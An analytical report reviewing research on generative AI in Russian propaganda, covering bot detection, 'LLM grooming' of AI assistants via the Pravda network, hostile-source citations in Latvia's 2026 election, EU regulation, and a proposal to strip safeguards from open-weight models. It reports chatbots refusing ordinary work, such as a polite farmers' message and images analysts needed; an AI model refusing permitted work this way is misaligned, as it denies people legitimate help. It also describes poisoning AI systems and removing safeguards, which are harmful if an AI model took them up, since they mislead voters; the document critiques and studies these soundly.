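The brief's figures show automation declining on X, despite its subtitle, *The Increased Role of Generative AI in Russian Propaganda*. Between May–October 2023 and November 2023–May 2024, the automated share of posts about NATO fell from 12% to 7% in English and from 24% to 15% in Russian. On VKontakte, it rose from 36% to 38%.

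These findings are compatible, because automated accounts don't need AI and human trolls can use it. It is less clear whether automation really fell. According to a footnote, better data collection and bot detection may cause "minor variations" from earlier periods. But both shares on X fell by more than a third, so either something changed on X or the new methods had a larger effect than the footnote suggests.

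A third possibility is that the bots became harder to find. Osavul's method starts by looking for groups of similar comments, and a bot that uses an LLM to vary its wording would be less likely to appear in one. The figures would fall even if the number of bots stayed the same. The centre's 2025 brief on coordinated messaging across platforms can't settle this by measuring coordination alone, since people can also coordinate by copying and pasting, as they did in the wheat campaign.

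### What AI assistants cited in Latvia's election

By 2026 the centre was studying LLM grooming, the practice of publishing material online so that AI models learn it or AI assistants cite it. AI assistants are chatbots or search features that answer questions with an LLM, often citing web pages, so the material can reach voters without going through social media.

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin blogs and media, is the main suspect in attempts to feed propaganda to AI systems. According to Riddle Russia, the American Sunlight Project found in February 2025 that the sites published about three million articles a year and had almost no genuine readers. It concluded that their main purpose was to get propaganda into AI systems. The lack of readers makes that explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the propaganda influences those systems.

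Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026 from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. They found that 34.6% of answers in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rates differed widely between the assistants, which rarely mentioned the sources' connection to a state.

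Most of the findings in *LLM grooming, measured* suggest that AI assistants cite hostile sources for reasons other than grooming. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the others went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The simplest explanation is that when an assistant is asked a question in Russian, its search tends to return pages in Russian, and Russian state outlets publish a great many of them. If the assistant doesn't check who owns a page, it will cite those outlets even if nobody has tried to manipulate it.

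The comparison with Sweden supports this. Of the Russian-language answers about the Swedish election, 20.9% cited hostile sources. A general weakness in Russian-language search would explain that, but a campaign aimed at Latvia would not. The researchers attributed Latvia's higher figure to its Russian-language media environment, which Moscow has tried to influence for years. This is plausible, but the gap of nearly 14 points is large, so language alone does not explain the whole result.

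Timing is weaker evidence. Latvian intelligence agencies had predicted a significant increase in covert propaganda during the campaign, according to The Odessa Journal's *Latvian intelligence agencies expect Russian information interference in the elections*, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no rise in hostile citations before the vote. This counts against a last-minute push to influence the assistants, though a network that had been publishing for years would not need one.

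Citations are also an incomplete measure of grooming. A model might learn a false claim in training and repeat it without a source, or cite a state outlet for a story that the Pravda network had copied. However, the answers were generally factual, which makes widespread contamination unlikely. For the same reason, the 34.6% is a limited measure of harm, since an assistant might cite the Kremlin's website simply to report what Putin said. The researchers measured what the assistants produced, and nobody yet knows how many Latvian voters asked them about the election or believed the answers.

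### The dispute over LLM grooming

The best-known figure in favour of grooming looks similar to the centre's but measures something different, so neither confirms the other. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. NewsGuard had asked about falsehoods already known to be on the network. The centre counted citations of any hostile-state source in answers about an election, and those answers were mostly accurate.

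Data voids may also explain NewsGuard's result, even if grooming didn't succeed. A data void is a subject on which a search finds few legitimate sources. If somebody invents a story about a Ukrainian general's villa, the only pages that mention the villa may be the ones spreading the story. An assistant searching for information about it will find those pages, whether or not they were meant to influence AI.

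Data voids don't explain the Latvian result, though, because hostile sources appeared there most often on well-documented topics, where the assistants had plenty of alternatives. The two accounts may apply to different questions. Asking about an obscure rumour can turn up only the rumour, while someone who asks in Russian about a major political issue can get Russian state media alongside other sources.

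*Talking Points*, a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested how ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek answered questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In tests run in October 2025 or earlier, almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. Questions biased towards Russia produced these citations more often, and questions about peace talks produced twice as many as questions about refugees.

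ISD found that language made little difference in its tests, which covered English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 results in Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 in French and German, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The big difference in the Latvian study was between Russian and the other languages. ISD did not test Russian, so its finding doesn't necessarily contradict the centre's.

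The centre's study was also far larger than earlier tests in Latvia. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), journalists asked five free chatbots four questions based on Kremlin messages, such as how the Baltic states treat local Russians. Four of the chatbots cited Russian-funded outlets or sites that spread Kremlin narratives. Gemini did best and Grok worst, but four questions are too few for a reliable ranking.

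### What others have found in Russian operations

Outside evidence confirms that propagandists now use AI routinely. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), examined 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found AI in 147 of them (27%), up from 41 the year before. The increase is probably real, but the sample is selective and investigators may have become better at spotting AI. The EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left the rest unattributed.

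Using more AI did not make the operations much more successful. The EEAS judged much of the AI material to be low quality, with little organic engagement and limited impact. Its examples include videos from Storm-1516, an operation that researchers have linked to Russian military intelligence. The EEAS thought average viewers could easily recognise these videos as fake. In her foreword to the report, EU foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas treats LLM grooming as an established fact. The report's analysis describes the Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, only as "suspected" of it, which is closer to the evidence.

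Storm-1516 can still reach a lot of people. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reported in July 2026 that the operation's fabricated stories about Armenia had reached millions of social media users. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four falsehoods that the operation then spread about the Baltic states between 30 July and 17 August, partly through copies of reputable news websites. Copying news outlets predates generative AI and doesn't require it. In November, Re:Baltica's *MP Removes Ukrainian Flag* (2026) reported that pro-Kremlin AI "satire" had also reached millions. However, a view only means that a post appeared on someone's screen.

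The contractor Two Six Technologies found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026, while each country kept between 5,000 and 11,000 of them active. The operators mostly reused old accounts for new campaigns and made little use of AI agents to create more. The company interprets this as a move towards greater sophistication. It has services to sell, but it would have had more to gain from reporting a large increase in posts.

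Jānis Sārts also thinks Russian operations are becoming more sophisticated and that AI is giving them new opportunities, Daily Baltic reported in December 2026. He was fairly calm about Latvia because its society had shown resilience and Russia now concentrated on larger allies, where it could achieve more. But he said Russia still used cyberattacks and pressure at the border to frighten people.

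Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats, likewise found that Russia-linked groups mostly used AI to do more of what they already did, with mixed results. It also warned that heavy media coverage of a weak campaign can make Russia look more influential than it is. Leaked documents show that Russian operators treat Western media attention as a measure of success and choose their next tactics accordingly.

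## What the centre recommends to NATO, governments and platforms

The centre's advice comes from several reports by different authors and has changed over time. In 2024 the reports mostly recommended that companies and lawmakers make AI content easier to recognise and harder to misuse. By 2026 two of the reports also recommended that Western states use the same technology offensively.

### Platforms and AI companies

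Haiduchyk and colleagues asked AI companies to make their output detectable, and platforms to label AI content and audit for it regularly. Their own tests had shown how much text the detectors missed, and they expected detection to get harder as models improved. They cited TikTok, which had recently begun labelling AI content, as an imperfect first step. TikTok made that decision before the report came out, so the centre's recommendations did not prompt it.

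Labels would have helped with some of the content the researchers found, such as party advertisements with AI images. They do less against hostile operators, who can use open-weight models and have no reason to label anything. By 2026 Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia worried that visible labels might make AI content seem normal instead of suspect. Neither report tested how readers react to a label.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia recommend that platforms look for accounts that act together before judging individual posts. They also suggest stricter identity checks in high-risk settings, lower ranking for content from suspected networks, and obstacles to mass engagement. These measures are meant to raise the operator's cost per person reached. This is the best-supported advice to platforms, because copying and timing exposed the Ukrainian wheat campaign and would have done so whether a person or an AI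 had written the text.

*Jānis Sārts* (Jakone, 2026), an interview in the Latvian magazine *Ir*, describes a study of 502 public channels on five platforms before Latvia's October election. Messages that matched the Kremlin's position more than doubled in three months, but ordinary users in comment sections spread most of them. A good coordination detector would not flag these users, since they are acting on their own, so this method would miss most of the messages.

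Haiduchyk and colleagues also wanted stronger safeguards in both commercial and open-weight models. The large differences in refusal rates in the centre's 2026 tests suggest that many developers could do better. But the 2024 report's example of good behaviour was Claude 3 Sonnet, which had refused to write even a polite message in favour of the farmers. Safeguards that strict would get in the way of ordinary campaigning, since a farmers' union might well want to send such a message.

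The centre's analysts have run into the same problem. In *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (January 2024), Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues regretted that ChatGPT and Google's Bard would not process images of people, and noted that the tools also would not process images of burning military vehicles. Anyone who monitors propaganda about the war in Ukraine has to examine many images of both kinds.

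### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in May 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. Haiduchyk and colleagues picked out four articles that matter for targeted persuasion:

- Article 2 exempts systems for exclusively military use, and many systems under free and open-source licences.
- Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions.
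- Article 6 defines high-risk systems, which the researchers took to include those that profile individuals.
- Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake has to disclose it.

The paper's main concern is the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act. Its executive summary says the Act does not apply to companies that develop open-source systems without making money from them. The legal chapter describes a narrower exemption, which does not cover high-risk systems or anything that falls under Article 5 or 50. A free system that generates text or images falls under Article 50, so its provider still has to mark the output.

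Enforcement is the main difficulty, because someone who downloads a model can remove the marking, and a Russian operator is unlikely to follow an EU disclosure rule. The researchers asked regulators to pay more attention to open-source tools. That might influence future releases, but regulators can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

The researchers also read Article 6 too broadly. Profiling makes a system high-risk only if it falls in one of the areas the Act lists, such as recruitment or influencing how people vote. A system used in a campaign to improve the image of farmers would not automatically be high-risk.

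The Act's Article 5 bans took effect in February 2025, and its original text set August 2026 for Article 50 and most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and giving generative systems already on the market more time to add the marking. The original dates are therefore no longer a reliable guide to what companies must do in December 2026. The marking rule did not result from the centre's August 2024 call for detectable output, because it was already law.

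### NATO and the armed forces

The AI Act does not bind NATO as an organisation. NATO has its own six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Haiduchyk and colleagues argued that the lawfulness principle makes the Act relevant anyway, because it commits NATO to using AI in line with national and international law. They also wanted lawmakers to settle accountability for the use of AI tools before attribution becomes a problem.

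*AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* is a practical guide for staff who analyse audiences and plan campaigns. Before a campaign, AI tools sort posts into topics and narratives, measure attitudes and help describe the audience. They can then draft messages and later track how the discussion changes. In Fredheim's trial, GPT-4's cost supported using it for such monitoring, but its accuracy did not. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also asked governments to agree on common standards for storing and sharing data, because the tools can't combine information from different sources without them.

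The guide is most useful where it warns about the methods it describes. Analysts who rely on personality profiles tend to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances, a mistake known as the fundamental attribution error. The guide therefore prefers the COM-B model, which considers opportunity as well as capability and motivation. It also cites criticism that earlier military campaigns relied on dashboards and statistics and neglected human contact, and warns that spending on AI tools could reduce the budget for interviews and focus groups.

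To show what a model can add, the researchers had GPT-4 react to a military exercise in Latvia as two invented audiences hostile to NATO: young Russian-speaking sports fans in large EU cities, and middle-aged Latvian-speaking men near the border. GPT-4 suggested using Russian rap or sport to reach the first group and wrote the slogan "NATO: Protecting Homes, Preserving Traditions" for the second. The researchers called the results generic and admitted that they had given the model little information.

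The centre has since gone much further with simulated audiences. It worked with private companies to develop InfoRange, a training platform on which AI generates the reactions of the public and outside actors. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists the platform's launch among the centre's most notable milestones. In October 2026, teams from 13 countries took part in the centre's SYNESIS 2026 exercise, practising on a simulated society from its AI laboratory.

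The teams had to prevent panic and keep society functioning through a series of incidents, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026). The simulation showed them whether they were keeping the public's confidence or losing it to the other side. To illustrate the need for speed, Sārts said that four hours after 19 drones entered Poland, a large online campaign began blaming Ukraine. He said some teams were doing well and others still had work to do, and that Ukrainian colleagues had rated the exercise highly.

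SYNESIS is the clearest case of the centre's advice being put into practice, although the centre did this itself. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal in June, calling for more NATO exercises that combine attacks on infrastructure with AI-enabled attacks on public communications. NATO StratCom COE had already scheduled the first SYNESIS planning conference for October 2025, so FDD's call didn't prompt it.

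How much the teams learned depends on whether the simulated people react as real ones would. If they don't, a team can get very good at the simulation without learning what works with real people. The centre's NextGen report warns that AI systems trained on synthetic audiences may produce distorted results. The centre could check for this by replaying a past incident, such as the drones in Poland, and comparing the simulated reaction with opinion polls from the time. According to Jakone, Sārts could not discuss the scenarios in detail, but the centre could publish this comparison without revealing them.

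### A resilience plan for the public

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also apply COM-B to defence. The behaviour they want is resistance to disinformation, and they use the model to find out what prevents a particular group from resisting it.

If people lack capability, the plan is to teach them to check claims against other sources, notice emotional manipulation, and recognise coordinated accounts. It also includes inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened form of a manipulation technique so that they recognise it later. If the problem is opportunity, platforms should change their design in the ways described above. If the problem is motivation, the researchers recommend staying in touch over a long period with communities that have high anxiety or little trust in institutions, instead of answering each false claim as it appears.

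The plan is sensible, and the researchers acknowledge possible side effects, such as inoculation making people overconfident or trusted local voices becoming targets when they speak out. But they report no trial of it, and evidence the centre has cited before raises doubts about one part, training people to look things up. Haiduchyk and colleagues cited a *Nature* study that found that searching online to check false news can increase belief in it, especially when the search returns poor sources. The training will therefore work better where reliable sources are available. The Latvian election study suggests that Russian speakers who ask an AI assistant are at a disadvantage here.

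### The NextGen report

In February 2026 the centre published a broader forecast, *The NextGen Information Environment* (Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili, 2026). It summarises four meetings held in Cambridge, Oxford and Riga during 2025. More than 40 people attended at least one meeting, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist David Deutsch, the economist Diane Coyle and the psychologist Sander van der Linden.

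The participants talked freely without preparing papers, and the report attributes no comment to anyone. This probably produced more unusual ideas than a formal panel would have. But the report gives no votes or probabilities, so readers can't tell a consensus from one expert's remark.

The report mainly expects influence operations to increasingly consist of machines targeting other machines. Personal AI agents will choose what people see, so attackers will write for the agents and first test their content on digital copies of a population. The report also expects that there will be more attempts to corrupt open-weight models with false training data, and that the public will trust AI systems more than institutions. Sārts's exercise and the centre's work on AI assistants make some of this easy to imagine. Other claims are much harder to accept, such as the report's statement, made without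 evidence, that predicting human consciousness is already possible.

Its proposals for political action cover everything from energy supply to drone warfare. Those closest to disinformation include:

- systems to detect content written for AI models
- security reviews when a buyer with political aims wants to acquire a digital platform
- cutting off operators' accounts and money, using a framework called D-RAIL
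- regulators with the technical skill to audit AI systems
- infrastructure that keeps sensitive data within national jurisdictions

The recommendations do not form a coherent programme, since they include both strengthening Europe's regulators and loosening excessive regulation without explaining how to balance the two. They also include promoting open-source AI in democracies, because people can inspect it and no single company controls it. The centre's other reports treat this openness mainly as a danger. Both views are defensible, but a government that wants to act on them needs to know which models the centre would restrict and which it would support.

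NATO StratCom COE announced a roundtable on the subject at the 2026 Munich Security Conference. The roundtable brings the ideas to senior officials, but it does not mean that any government has adopted them.

### Offensive influence with stripped models

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia give the most contested advice at the end of *Beyond Spam Bots*, where they propose that Western defence and intelligence agencies remove the safeguards from open-weight models and use the models in their adversaries' information spaces. The models would write fluently in local languages, at scale, and adopt personas that suit the culture. The researchers want this done in controlled programmes with appropriate governance, but they don't describe that governance.

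Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili argue that a purely defensive posture "cedes initiative" to adversaries who use the same tools without restraint. They believe the shift to offensive communication has already happened and only its form is undecided. They want democracies to impose consequences on attackers instead of answering one narrative after another. The centre followed in July with Colley (2026), which argues in *Counter-FIMI* for disrupting hostile actors. This position has some merit, because a government that only issues rebuttals will usually be late. In the Polish case, four hours were enough for the other side to set the terms of the debate.

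However, governments can penalise disinformation operators without using fake personas. In her foreword to the EEAS report, Kaja Kallas lists sanctions on operators and those who help them, law enforcement, and regulation of digital spaces. Governments can do all of these openly and defend them in court. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia group counter-messages, attacks on propaganda infrastructure and strategic influence together as legitimate offensive operations, although each raises different legal questions.

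The proposal also conflicts with the researchers' call for regulation. Earlier in the report, they call the removal of safeguards alarmingly easy and complain that current rules do nothing to stop it. A state can consistently forbid citizens things it allows its army, such as explosives. But model files are easy to copy, and the researchers do not explain how an agency would keep its own versions from leaking. An agency that depends on freely available models would also have a reason to oppose limits on their release.

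NATO doctrine is another obstacle to the proposal. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues explained in January 2024 that NATO's psychological operations use true information that people can attribute to NATO, an ally or a partner. An invented persona, such as a Russian pensioner, run from a NATO headquarters would break that rule even if everything it wrote was true. Supporters could reply that national intelligence services work under different rules, and that a secret operation can still answer to ministers and a parliamentary committee. That would answer part of the objection, but the proposal leaves out the details of oversight that this reply depends on.

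The democratic objection is harder to answer because Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia make it themselves when they call the fabrication of social consensus an attack on the way democratic societies tell truth from falsehood. Russian-language posts written for Moscow can also reach voters in Riga, so the objection applies even though the intended targets would live under governments that already deny them open debate. Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili favour offensive communication but want automated decision systems to have outside audits, explainable outputs and democratic oversight. They put public trust ahead of operational speed, which Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia consider decisive.

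A truthful campaign also probably wouldn't need models with their safeguards removed. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote the centre's political messages in 2024 with their safeguards in place. An agency has good reason to keep its plans off an American company's servers, but it can do that by running an ordinary open-weight model on its own machines. There is also no good evidence of a benefit to weigh against the risks, since the centre has not explained its seven-day campaign and covert persuasion by a chatbot has had little effect. Removing the safeguards mainly gives an agency a model that will write falsehoods and abuse, which would be the hardest things for a NATO government to defend if the operation became public.
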